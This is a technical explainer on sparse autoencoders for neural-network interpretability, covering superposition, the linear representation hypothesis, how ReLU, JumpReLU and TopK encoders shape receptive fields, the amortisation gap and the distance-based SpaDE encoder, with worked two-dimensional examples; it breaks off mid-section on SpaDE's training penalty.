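# Sparse Autoencoders as Hypotheses About How Neural Networks Represent Concepts

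## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its two halves claim

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of numbers from inside the larger network into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original numbers from the few nonzero entries. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to study what a trained network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. They hope each nonzero entry will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a day of the week or a dog's ear.

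Researchers use SAEs because they do not know in advance how a network stores what it has learned. But the designer of an SAE fixes the form of its encoder and decoder before training, and each form fits some arrangements of concepts better than others. Anyone who uses an SAE to identify a network's concepts therefore relies on two hypotheses about the network, one built into each half, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

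### Activations, concepts and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many vision models process an image as small patches. At every layer, the network holds a vector for each token or patch, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. A concept here is a property of the input that the network represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require only that a concept be a unit of information that recurs across contexts. "Financial institution" qualifies, but the word "bank" does not because it has two meanings. Some concepts may have no name in any human language.

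The simplest way to look for concepts is to read the activation one coordinate at a time. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, researchers call a coordinate a neuron. Some neurons track a single thing, such as those in early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context, so seeing it switch on tells you very little about the input.

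One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the activation has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a network could give each concept one of these. A concept would then also register slightly along every direction that overlaps with its own, which is called interference. If concepts are rare, they seldom occur together, and the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the trained network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the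 network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Whether large language models do the same is still unproven, and polysemantic neurons alone do not settle it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two concepts each have their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, but the directions stay at right angles and do not overlap. With or without superposition, then, researchers have to find directions that differ from the neuron axes. But if superposition is real, the concepts also outnumber the dimensions, so older tools such as principal component analysis cannot find them all, because they return at most one direction per dimension.

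### The equations, and an example in two dimensions

Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the SAE have p latents, where p is usually several times n. The SAE computes

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

The matrix W and the vector b hold the encoder's weights and biases. The function g sets many entries to zero; the simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is the code, and each of its p entries is a latent. The columns of D are the atoms d₁, …, dₚ, which together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each atom by the value of its latent, sums the results, and adds an offset b′.

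Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the average, over a large sample of activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₚ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent values weighted by λ. Penalising the number of active latents directly would give gradient descent no signal, as Barez and colleagues explain, because that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. With the sum, training could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every atom to match, so designers usually hold the atoms at length 1. Even then, the penalty pulls latents below their proper values. If an activation is exactly 2 times one atom, the latent value that minimises the loss is 2 − λ/2 instead of 2.

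For a concrete case, take two dimensions and three atoms of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart (an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also analyse):

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Let the rows of W equal the atoms, both biases be zero, and g be ReLU. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0) and its dot products with the three atoms are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. Two dimensions can represent three concepts in this way, as long as only one concept is present at a time.

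If the second concept is also present, with strength 1, the activation becomes 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.866). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The correct code is (2, 1, 0), so the first latent is too weak and the second is off even though its concept is present. The squared error is 0.75. With λ = 0.1, the encoder's code has a loss of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the correct code.

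The atoms in this example are correct, so the error comes entirely from the encoder. Different weights would fix this input, but none would fix every pair, because the three atoms sum to zero. If a row of W has a dot product of 1 with d₂, its dot products with d₁ and d₃ must sum to −1, so at least one of the other concepts will lower the second latent.

### The decoder as the linear representation hypothesis

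The decoder adds up fixed vectors, each scaled by one number. That describes an activation well only if the network builds its activations in roughly this way, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. People have attached the name to several related observations, so Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, state a precise version. An activation x with n dimensions satisfies the hypothesis if x = Dz for some dictionary D of p atoms of length 1, under three conditions:

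- There are many more atoms than dimensions: p ≫ n.
- The atoms are nearly orthogonal: |dᵢ·dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different atoms, with ε small.
- Few atoms are active at once: at most k entries of z differ from zero, with k ≪ p.

The conditions depend on one another. If a later layer reads the strength of concept i by taking the dot product of x with dᵢ, it gets zᵢ plus interference, the sum of zⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) over the other active concepts. If no strength exceeds 1 in size, the interference is at most kε, so the reading is reliable when k and ε are both small. But ε cannot be arbitrarily small once atoms outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, by which some pair among p unit vectors in n dimensions must overlap by at least √((p − n)/(n(p − 1))). For three vectors in a plane this is 0.5, the same overlap as in the example above, which is why that example went wrong so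 easily. For 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions it is about 0.035, so overlaps can be much smaller than in the plane.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Word vectors can be roughly added and subtracted by meaning, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. Elhage and colleagues also argue that a layer can pick up a concept stored along a direction in one step, because it begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. This evidence doesn't show that every concept is stored as a direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are best represented by directions, from a weak version, in which only some are. They cite several counterexamples to the strong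 version and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

An SAE's decoder is the equation x = Dz plus an offset, with z and D learned in training. The designer makes the number of atoms, p, larger than the number of dimensions, n, and the penalty encourages z to be sparse. The loss has no term for the angles between atoms, but the encoder relies on their being nearly orthogonal. It computes each latent from a single dot product, which picks up little interference from other atoms only if the atoms barely overlap.

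The decoder also has built-in assumptions that the three conditions leave implicit. A concept must contribute the same vector wherever it occurs, and one number must be enough to describe how it is present. Shi and colleagues list two more assumptions for treating the atoms as the network's own concepts. The data must determine a single dictionary, and the concept must be visible at the one layer under study. A trained SAE returns a reconstruction whether or not these assumptions hold.

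### Where the idea came from

This way of describing data is older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at one place, one angle and one scale. They modelled an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, which correspond to atoms, and minimised the squared error plus a penalty on codes that spread their activity over many coefficients. This penalty can also be read as a prior probability over codes. They first tested the method on artificial images built from parts they had chosen, and it recovered those parts. Then they trained 192 basis functions on patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The vast majority became confined to one place, oriented and selective for scale, much like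 the cells. Principal component analysis of similar patches had not given that result.

Olshausen and Field's system used an iterative search to find the best coefficients for each patch, instead of an encoder in the modern sense. They then mapped where each unit responded by presenting single spots at every position, and compared the maps with the basis functions. The two were very similar but not identical, and they attributed the main difference to the sparseness cost, which makes units more selective. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined the case of more basis functions than dimensions. There the functions overlap, the code uses only those needed, and a unit's response is no longer a purely linear function of the image. Even in this early work, what a unit added to the reconstruction differed from what it responded to.

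The first SAEs for language models followed in 2023. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) credits the ReLU version to Cunningham and colleagues and to Bricken and colleagues. The data were now activations instead of photographs, and a one-layer encoder replaced the search because searching would have been too slow for the number of activations a language model produces. Researchers now use this design mainly as a baseline.

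### The encoder as a separate claim

To say what the encoder adds, Hindupur and colleagues borrow the notion of a receptive field from neuroscience. The receptive field of latent k is the set of all activations for which the latent is on:

Fₖ = {x : zₖ(x) > 0}

With a ReLU, latent k is on wherever wₖ·x + bₖ > 0, where wₖ is the k-th row of W. This region, the latent's receptive field, is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the two-dimensional example, the second latent's receptive field is the half-plane −0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂ > 0, and the troublesome activation (1.5, 0.866) lies on its edge.

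A latent is monosemantic when it is active for only one concept. Its receptive field must include the activations that carry the concept and exclude all others. If an SAE design allows only receptive fields of a certain shape, it can isolate a concept only if a region of that shape can separate the concept's activations from the rest. The design therefore implies a claim about where concepts lie in activation space. This claim does not follow from the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns how activations are composed. Classical sparse coding implies no such claim because it can use any code that lowers its loss, whereas an SAE can use only codes that its encoder can compute. Hindupur and colleagues express this restriction as a projection onto a set of allowed codes that differs from one design to another.

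Shi and colleagues review results that compare a purely linear readout with sparse optimisation. A single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k², whereas sparse optimisation can use a number proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. An encoder with a ReLU is not purely linear, so these results do not apply exactly, but they suggest that restricting the encoder to a simple readout can make it considerably worse at recovering features.

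There is also an argument for keeping the encoder simple. The network under study processes its activations with weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, so it might be unable to use a concept that only an iterative search could extract. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to Bricken and colleagues. It seems reasonable, but the later researchers who took it up left open whether it holds empirically.

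One half can fail while the other succeeds. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with known concepts, 22 of which had an atom that matched the concept's true direction with a cosine above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of those 22 still had a latent that stayed off whenever the concept was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the number rose as high as 17.

### Scores for an SAE

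Researchers usually begin with two numbers. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation and both sums run over the test data. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. The sparsity level, written L0, is the average number of latents that are on for one activation. Some designs fix this number in advance, in which case it is written k. The two scores trade off, since more active latents generally allow a better reconstruction.

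Neither score depends on what the latents stand for. In the example with two concepts, the activation has a squared length of 3 and the squared error is 0.75, so the SAE accounts for three quarters of the activation but misses one of the two concepts entirely. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) objects for a similar reason to the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity.

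The F1 score measures how well a latent detects a named concept. Suppose a text contains 100 names of weekdays, and a latent is on for 50 tokens, 40 of which are weekdays. Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is 0.8, and its recall, the share of weekdays it finds, is 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53. F1 tests the encoder's claim much more directly than explained variance does, because it compares the latent's receptive field with the places where the concept occurs. However, it can't be computed for a concept that nobody has labeled, and a high F1 doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

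### How to test a hypothesis of this kind

The most direct test is to derive a prediction from the design and check it by experiment. The receptive field of a ReLU latent is a half-space. If the activations for one concept lie in the middle of those for several others, no half-space can isolate them, and the F1 score for that concept should stay low however well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

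Researchers can also build data that violate an assumption. They choose the ground-truth features, generate activations from them, and compare the trained SAE with those features. Costa and colleagues, for example, generate concepts from a tree in which concepts on different levels are exactly orthogonal but concepts on the same level may overlap heavily, which breaks the near-orthogonality condition. Such an experiment can establish what an SAE does when its assumption fails, but finding out whether the assumption fails in a real language model requires evidence from that model.

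With real networks, the usual safeguard is to compare the results with those from an untrained network. Shi and colleagues report a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) of a model trained on transcripts of chess games, where SAE latents can be checked against the actual state of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their latents. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the same model scored 0.01, so the result depended on what the model had learned. Linear classifiers trained with labels reached 0.98, which means the SAEs missed some of the information that was there. The study also shows that a score can mislead without a suitable control. The SAEs scored 0.52 at the model's first layer, even though the classifiers found little information about the board there. Most pieces in an early position stand where they started, and when the researchers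 left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

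## What ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders can pick out

Three popular SAE designs, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, differ mainly in g, the function that the encoder applies to the pre-activation vector v = Wx + b. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur and colleagues showed that the choice of g determines the shape of the receptive fields, and therefore which arrangements of concepts the latents can isolate.

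### Nonlinearities as projections

Projecting a vector v onto a set S means replacing v with the closest point of S:

Π(v) = the vector π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S is the set of all vectors without negative entries. The vector in S closest to v keeps v's positive entries and has zeros in place of the negative ones, which is what ReLU returns.

TopK, which Hindupur and colleagues credit to Makhzani and Frey (2013) and Gao and colleagues (2024), keeps the k largest positive entries of a vector v and sets the rest to zero. Its set S contains the vectors with no negative entries and at most k nonzero entries. Setting an entry vᵢ to zero adds vᵢ² to the squared distance from v, so the closest point in S keeps the k largest positive entries.

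JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), has a learned threshold θᵢ for each latent. An entry above its threshold passes through unchanged, and any other entry becomes zero. This is a sum of two pieces instead of a single projection:

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ·H(v − θ)

The step function H returns 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. Applying H to each entry of a vector is also a projection, because it gives the same result as adding ½ to each entry and then taking the closest vector of zeros and ones.

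For v = (2, 0.3, −1, 0.9), ReLU returns (2, 0.3, 0, 0.9). TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 both return (2, 0, 0, 0.9). For the weaker input (0.4, 0.3, −1, 0.2), TopK still keeps two entries, but JumpReLU keeps none.

The designs also reach sparsity differently in training. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because k already limits the number of active latents. JumpReLU penalises that number directly, and training uses an approximate gradient because the penalty has no usable one.

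### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

An SAE, unlike classical sparse coding, can use only the codes that its encoder computes. Hindupur and colleagues write this restriction as a two-level problem:

- Outer problem: choose the dictionary and the encoder's weights to minimise the sum of ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z), where R is the sparsity penalty.
- Inner problem: for each x, let z be the point of S closest to Wx + b.

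The encoder solves the inner problem by returning the allowed code closest to the pre-activation. This problem does not involve the dictionary, so its solution may not be the code that best reconstructs x. Training can make the two codes match only by adjusting W and b.

In the earlier example with three atoms 120 degrees apart, the pre-activation was (1.5, 0, −1.5) and the correct code was (2, 1, 0). The correct code is in ReLU's set because it has no negative entries. But the encoder returns (1.5, 0, 0) because that code is closer to the pre-activation, at a distance of 1.5 rather than 1.87.

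For ReLU, the set S allows every code that nonnegative sparse coding allows. The encoder is restricted because it combines S with a single linear map. The pre-activation has p entries but depends on only n numbers, so it can't take arbitrary values. TopK's set also excludes every code with more than k active latents.

### From receptive fields to assumptions

The inputs x that activate a ReLU latent form a half-space. A JumpReLU latent is active when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > θᵢ, which is also a half-space, with a shifted boundary. Either kind of latent can be monosemantic only if a flat boundary separates its concept from everything else.

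Whether a TopK latent is on depends on the other latents, so its receptive field has a different shape. With k = 1 and no biases, latent i is on only where wᵢ·x > wⱼ·x for every other latent j. Each comparison is equivalent to (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x > 0, which defines a half-space with the origin on its boundary. These half-spaces intersect in a pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base, or a hyperpyramid in higher dimensions. For larger k, each possible set of k latents has its own hyperpyramid, defined by k(p − k) comparisons between latents in the set and latents outside it. The receptive field of latent i is the union of the hyperpyramids for all the sets that include it.

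Multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change these comparisons, so only the direction of x determines whether a TopK latent is on. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK assumes concepts are separable by angle.

They derive a second assumption from TopK's fixed number of active latents, k. Suppose the activations for one concept vary along 2 independent directions and those for another along 20. Each active latent contributes one direction to the reconstruction, so the first concept needs about 2 active latents and the second about 20. ReLU and JumpReLU can use different numbers of latents for different inputs. TopK uses the same number for both concepts, so it suits data in which all concepts have the same dimension.

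Hindupur and colleagues cite two examples as evidence that real networks violate these assumptions. The first is "onion" features, which Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks and which differ in magnitude instead of direction. The second is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The circle is good evidence that concepts differ in dimension, because other concepts need only one direction. It is weaker evidence against flat boundaries, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. Each day is therefore still linearly separable, as Vompa notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026).

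### Five clusters in the plane

A small example shows both kinds of failure. Let five concepts form tight clusters of equal size, with only one concept present at a time:

A at (1, 0), B at (3, 0), C at (−3, 0), D at (0, 3), E at (0, −3)

No half-plane contains A without containing another cluster. To see why, note that A = ⅔B + ⅓C. For any weights w and bias b, it follows that

w·A + b = ⅔(w·B + b) + ⅓(w·C + b)

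If the latent is off at both B and C, neither term on the right is positive, so the latent is off at A too. A ReLU latent can at best be on for A and one other cluster, for instance wherever x₁ > 0.5. Its recall for A is then 1 and its precision is ½, so its F1 score is ⅔. The proof holds for any bias, so JumpReLU's thresholds do not help.

TopK without biases fails on A for another reason. B is exactly 3 times A, so every pre-activation at B is 3 times its value at A, and the ranking is the same. TopK therefore selects the same latents at both points, and a larger k would not change that.

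Both failures can occur without causing reconstruction error. For example, if the four atoms are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the rows of W equal the atoms, and all biases are zero, then each cluster centre activates a single latent under ReLU, or under TopK with k = 1, and the decoder reconstructs the centre exactly. The first latent is active for both A and B, with strength 1 for A and 3 for B.

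The example also shows a gap in the usual argument for the ReLU encoder, that the design follows from the linear representation hypothesis. The decoder's equation x = Dz holds exactly for these cluster centres, with one atom active at a time, yet no flat boundary isolates A. The equation describes what each activation is made of, but whether a boundary can isolate a concept also depends on where all the other activations lie.

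Unlike ReLU, TopK fails only when the biases are left out. With biases, latent i beats latent j when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + bᵢ − bⱼ > 0, so the boundary between them need not pass through the origin. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that the regions where a TopK encoder selects the same latents then form a power diagram. For k = 1, this assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance, after subtracting a constant specific to each centre. The example can therefore be solved by giving each cluster a latent whose weights equal the cluster's centre, with a bias of −0.5 for A and −4.5 for the others. At A, the latent for A has a pre-activation of 0.5 and the other four are negative. At B, the latent for B has a pre-activation of 4.5 and the next highest is 2.5. The latents for C, D and E win at their own clusters in the same way.

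Hindupur and colleagues define TopK without these biases but note that typical implementations subtract one shared vector from every activation before encoding. This moves the tips of the hyperpyramids from the origin to that vector. Measured from (2, 1), the five clusters lie in five different directions, although A and E are only 18 degrees apart. So whether clusters are "separable by angle" depends on the point from which the angles are measured, and the requirement applies only to encoders without a separate bias for each latent.

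### Does each concept need its own latent?

The derivation of these assumptions relies on defining success as one latent being on for one concept and nothing else. Some of the failures disappear under a looser definition that lets several latents cover one concept. Suppose B, C, D and E form one concept, "far from the centre". No half-plane contains all four and excludes A, so no ReLU latent can isolate this concept. But four latents can cover it, one for each cluster, and each is on only where the concept is present.

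Cluster A is harder to pick out, because every ReLU latent that is on at A is also on at another cluster. Two latents can still identify it together. If one is on where x₁ > 0.5 and the other where x₁ > 2, A is the only cluster where the first is on and the second is off. Someone who inspects latents one at a time would miss A, but a classifier trained on the whole code could find it. The theory therefore limits what a single latent can isolate, not what information the code contains. In a plain-language account of their work, Hindupur and colleagues write that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its geometric bounds. That is too strong, because many latents in this example can be on at A, although they also respond to something else.

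A defender of the linear representation hypothesis might also deny that A and B are different concepts. Under the hypothesis, two activations on the same ray carry one concept at two strengths, so a shared latent is correct. The five clusters are evidence against an encoder only if the network itself treats A and B as different concepts. Onion features suggest that some networks do this, but the evidence comes from recurrent networks, not large language models.

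Hindupur and colleagues also simplify by studying concepts that exclude one another, which they list among their limitations. In superposition, activations are sums of several concepts, so two receptive fields should overlap wherever both concepts are present, and separate clusters no longer describe the data well. For TopK, k then has to match the number of concepts present as well as their dimensions, and that number can change from token to token.

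### When several concepts are present at once

In superposition there are more atoms than dimensions, so the atoms can't all be at right angles to each other. If they were, a linear decoder would make the dot product of x with dᵢ equal the strength zᵢ, and the activations with concept i would be exactly those in the half-space dᵢ·x > 0, which has a flat boundary.

For the three atoms in the plane, no ReLU latent can be on exactly when the first concept is present. The activations d₁ + 3d₂ = (−0.5, 2.6) and d₁ + 3d₃ = (−0.5, −2.6) both contain that concept, but their midpoint, (−0.5, 0) = ½d₂ + ½d₃, does not. A ReLU latent is on in a half-plane, so if it is on at both points, it is also on at their midpoint. The activation still determines which concepts are present, because every activation in this plane has only one nonnegative code with at most two active atoms, and a search would find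 that code.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, as this example does. Linear representation is the assumption built into the decoder. Linear accessibility means that, for each concept, a dot product with some fixed vector recovers the concept's strength. As mentioned earlier, they proved that the number of dimensions needed for linear accessibility grows nearly as k².

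They also extended the lower bound to encoders with a bias and an activation function, for concepts that are simply present or absent. If an increasing function of wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive exactly when concept i is present, then wᵢ·x must be larger for every activation with the concept than for any without it, so a threshold on wᵢ·x would detect the concept just as well. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore gain almost nothing over a linear readout for detecting concepts. The proof does not cover TopK, because each TopK latent's output depends on the others.

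How much this matters depends on how many concepts are present at once. Shi and colleagues point out that when this number, k, is fixed, the number of concepts a linear map can read still grows exponentially with the dimension. For a million concepts with 100 present, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. Transformers often have around 4,000. The estimates leave out unknown constant factors, so they indicate a rough scale rather than a threshold.

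These bounds also require the readout to work for every combination of concepts, including the most awkward. Vompa instead asks what it takes to succeed on a typical input, assuming that the concept vectors point in random directions and that strengths do not exceed 1. Ignoring noise, it is enough to have

n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2p/δ)

where p is the number of concepts, ε the largest acceptable error and δ the chance of exceeding it. This grows in proportion to k instead of k². With a million concepts, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for 100 concepts at once and about 3,100 for 20. The formula is conservative, so fewer dimensions may do. On the other hand, the directions in a real network are not random, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

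### The amortisation gap

An SAE encoder performs amortised inference. Training produces a single function that computes each activation's code in one pass, instead of running a separate search for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE in these terms. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's codes fall short of the best sparse codes. It is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

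O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-step encoder must have an amortisation gap whenever there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two concepts can occur together. They assume that the sparse codes can be recovered in principle.

The proof uses p activations, each containing a single concept at strength 1, with their pre-activations arranged in a p × p table. For ReLU to return the right codes, the diagonal entries must equal 1 and all others must be zero or negative. When concepts 1 and 2 occur together, the pre-activation of latent 1 is 1 plus concept 2's contribution, because the encoder's first step is linear. That sum must still be 1, so the contribution must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so the table must be the identity matrix, which has rank p. But the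 pre-activations come from n-dimensional activations, so the table's rank cannot exceed n, which is smaller than p.

ReLU removes negative interference from a latent whose concept is absent, but it can't remove interference from a latent whose concept is present. This is the error in the first example with three atoms, where the second concept lowered the first latent from 2 to 1.5.

The theorem is weaker than its title might suggest, because it requires the right strength for every possible sparse code, and a single failure is enough for a gap. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work had proved a more favourable result for typical inputs. An encoder that starts close to the true dictionary recovers most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how large the gap is in practice.

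Their first experiments used synthetic data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 concepts active at a time. They compared an SAE's ReLU encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one extra layer, and with methods that search for each code. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered strengths. When the encoders could train on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. When all methods had the true dictionary, an MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and a search that started from the SAE's codes did best. With 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions, the MLP's advantage was slightly larger.

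The result changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Searching for better codes while keeping the SAE's dictionary barely improved on the SAE's own encoder. Full sparse coding, which also used the search while learning the dictionary, scored more than 10% higher. A better encoder seems to help much less if it is added only after training.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this more directly, and included the JumpReLU and TopK designs that O'Neill and colleagues left out. They tested on combinations of concepts withheld from the training data. A search with the true dictionary predicted whether a chosen concept was strong with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. A search with an SAE's dictionary did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's encoder, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong direction. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the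 main limit on performance.

The encoder may still be partly responsible. In the two-level problem, the dictionary learns from the encoder's codes, so poor codes could lead to poor atoms. But the encoder can't be the whole explanation, because classical dictionary learning, which searches for each code throughout training instead of using an encoder, also failed with 5,000 concepts. Its atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

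The evidence from real networks is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE, a system with an MLP encoder, and a system that searches for each code on activations from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Another language model wrote explanations for 500 latents from each system, and they scored how well each explanation predicted which text would activate its latent. The median F1 score was 0.83 with the MLP encoder and about 0.6 with the SAE. This suggests that a more powerful encoder need not produce less interpretable latents, though it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the concepts found. The system that searches for each code also scored only about 0.6, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor tuning.

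Vompa added correction steps to a TopK encoder. Each step computes the reconstruction error, adjusts the latents and keeps the k largest. On activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, 16 steps raised explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, explained variance stayed at about 0.999, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions hurt its predictions slightly more than replacing them with plain TopK's reconstructions. A different iterative encoder, based on matching pursuit, reduced the damage by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few very strong latents dominating the language model's codes, which matching pursuit handles well because it removes the largest contributions first.

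## An encoder based on distance, and the experiments that compared four designs

ReLU and JumpReLU failed on the five clusters because no flat boundary isolates the inner cluster A. TopK without biases failed because A and B lie in the same direction. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to avoid both problems and to let the number of active latents differ between concepts. They offer it as an example of how to derive an encoder from a belief about how concepts are arranged, and don't claim that it is the best SAE for every purpose.

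### From distances to a code

Each SpaDE latent has a prototype, which is a learned point wᵢ in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation x to every prototype and turns it into a score:

vᵢ = −s‖x − wᵢ‖²

The scale s is a positive number that SpaDE also learns in training. The nearest prototype gets the highest score.

A function called sparsemax then converts the scores into a code. Martins and Astudillo introduced it in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) as an alternative to softmax, the function that neural networks commonly use to turn scores into probabilities. Both functions return numbers that sum to 1, but softmax makes all of them positive, whereas sparsemax can return exact zeros. Sparsemax is a projection in the same sense as ReLU and TopK. Its allowed set is the probability simplex, which contains every vector whose entries are nonnegative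 and sum to 1. The closest point in that set has the form

zᵢ = max(vᵢ − τ, 0)

where the threshold τ is the number that makes the entries sum to 1.

Suppose the five prototypes sit at the cluster centres. The squared distances from A to the prototypes of A, B, C, D and E are 0, 4, 16, 10 and 10. With a scale of 1, the scores are 0, −4, −16, −10 and −10, and the threshold is −1. The code is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so only A's latent is on. With a scale of 0.1, the scores are 0, −0.4, −1.6, −1 and −1, and the threshold is −0.7. A's latent then has the value 0.7, B's has 0.3, and the others are off.

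A latent is on exactly when the amounts by which higher scores exceed its own add up to less than 1. At A, B's latent therefore stays off if the scale is at least 0.25. Below 0.25, both latents are on at both clusters, and SpaDE isolates A no better than the best half-plane does. SpaDE can therefore isolate A, but only if training finds a suitable scale.

With a scale of 1, the receptive field of A's latent is a bounded region around the cluster. It runs from −1.125 to 2.25 along the horizontal axis, and boundaries towards D and E close it off above and below. A half-plane, by contrast, always extends to infinity. So do the receptive fields of prototypes at the edge of the data, because some latent must be on for every activation. For example, B's latent has the value 1 at (100, 0), the same as at B itself.

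The number of active latents can vary because the simplex contains codes with any number of nonzero entries from 1 to p. Codes at its corners have one active latent, those along its edges have two, and those inside its triangular faces have three. In the example with a scale of 0.1, two latents are active at A, one at C, and all five at the origin.

### What the distances contribute

Expanding the square shows how close SpaDE is to the standard designs:

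−s‖x − wᵢ‖² = 2s wᵢ·x − s‖wᵢ‖² − s‖x‖²

The last term is the same for every latent, so it shifts all the scores and the threshold by the same amount and leaves the code unchanged. SpaDE is therefore equivalent to a linear encoder with weights 2swᵢ and biases −s‖wᵢ‖², followed by sparsemax. The biases lower the scores more for prototypes farther from the origin, which stops B from scoring highest at A merely because B's prototype is longer.

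The TopK encoder that isolated A in the previous section also ranked the latents by distance, because its biases of −0.5 and −4.5 equal −½‖wᵢ‖². Unlike TopK, sparsemax lets the number of active latents vary.

Hindupur and colleagues also prove that SpaDE behaves like a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases change from one region of activation space to the next. This follows because SpaDE's code is a linear function of the activation plus a constant as long as the set of active latents stays the same.

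*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) also uses sparsemax so that sparsity can vary between activations, but it scores latents by similarity instead of distance. The two scoring methods can turn on different latents. With prototypes at the five centres and plain dot products as scores, A's latent scores 1 at A and B's scores 3, so only B's latent is on at A. At B the scores are 3 and 9, so again only B's latent is on.

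### What the decoder and the penalty do

Because SpaDE's code sums to 1, its decoder returns a weighted average of the atoms. Each atom acts as a location instead of a direction that the decoder can stretch to any length, so SpaDE doesn't hold atoms at length 1. Hindupur and colleagues prove that this decoder can still describe any data generated by standard sparse coding, provided the data is scaled down by a constant factor and the dictionary has an extra atom at zero to take up unused weight. The proof covers only the decoder, so it does not guarantee that the encoder will compute the right weights.

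The usual sparsity penalty would have no effect on SpaDE, because the latent values always sum to 1. Training uses a penalty weighted by distance instead, taken from an earlier method called K-Deep Simplex:

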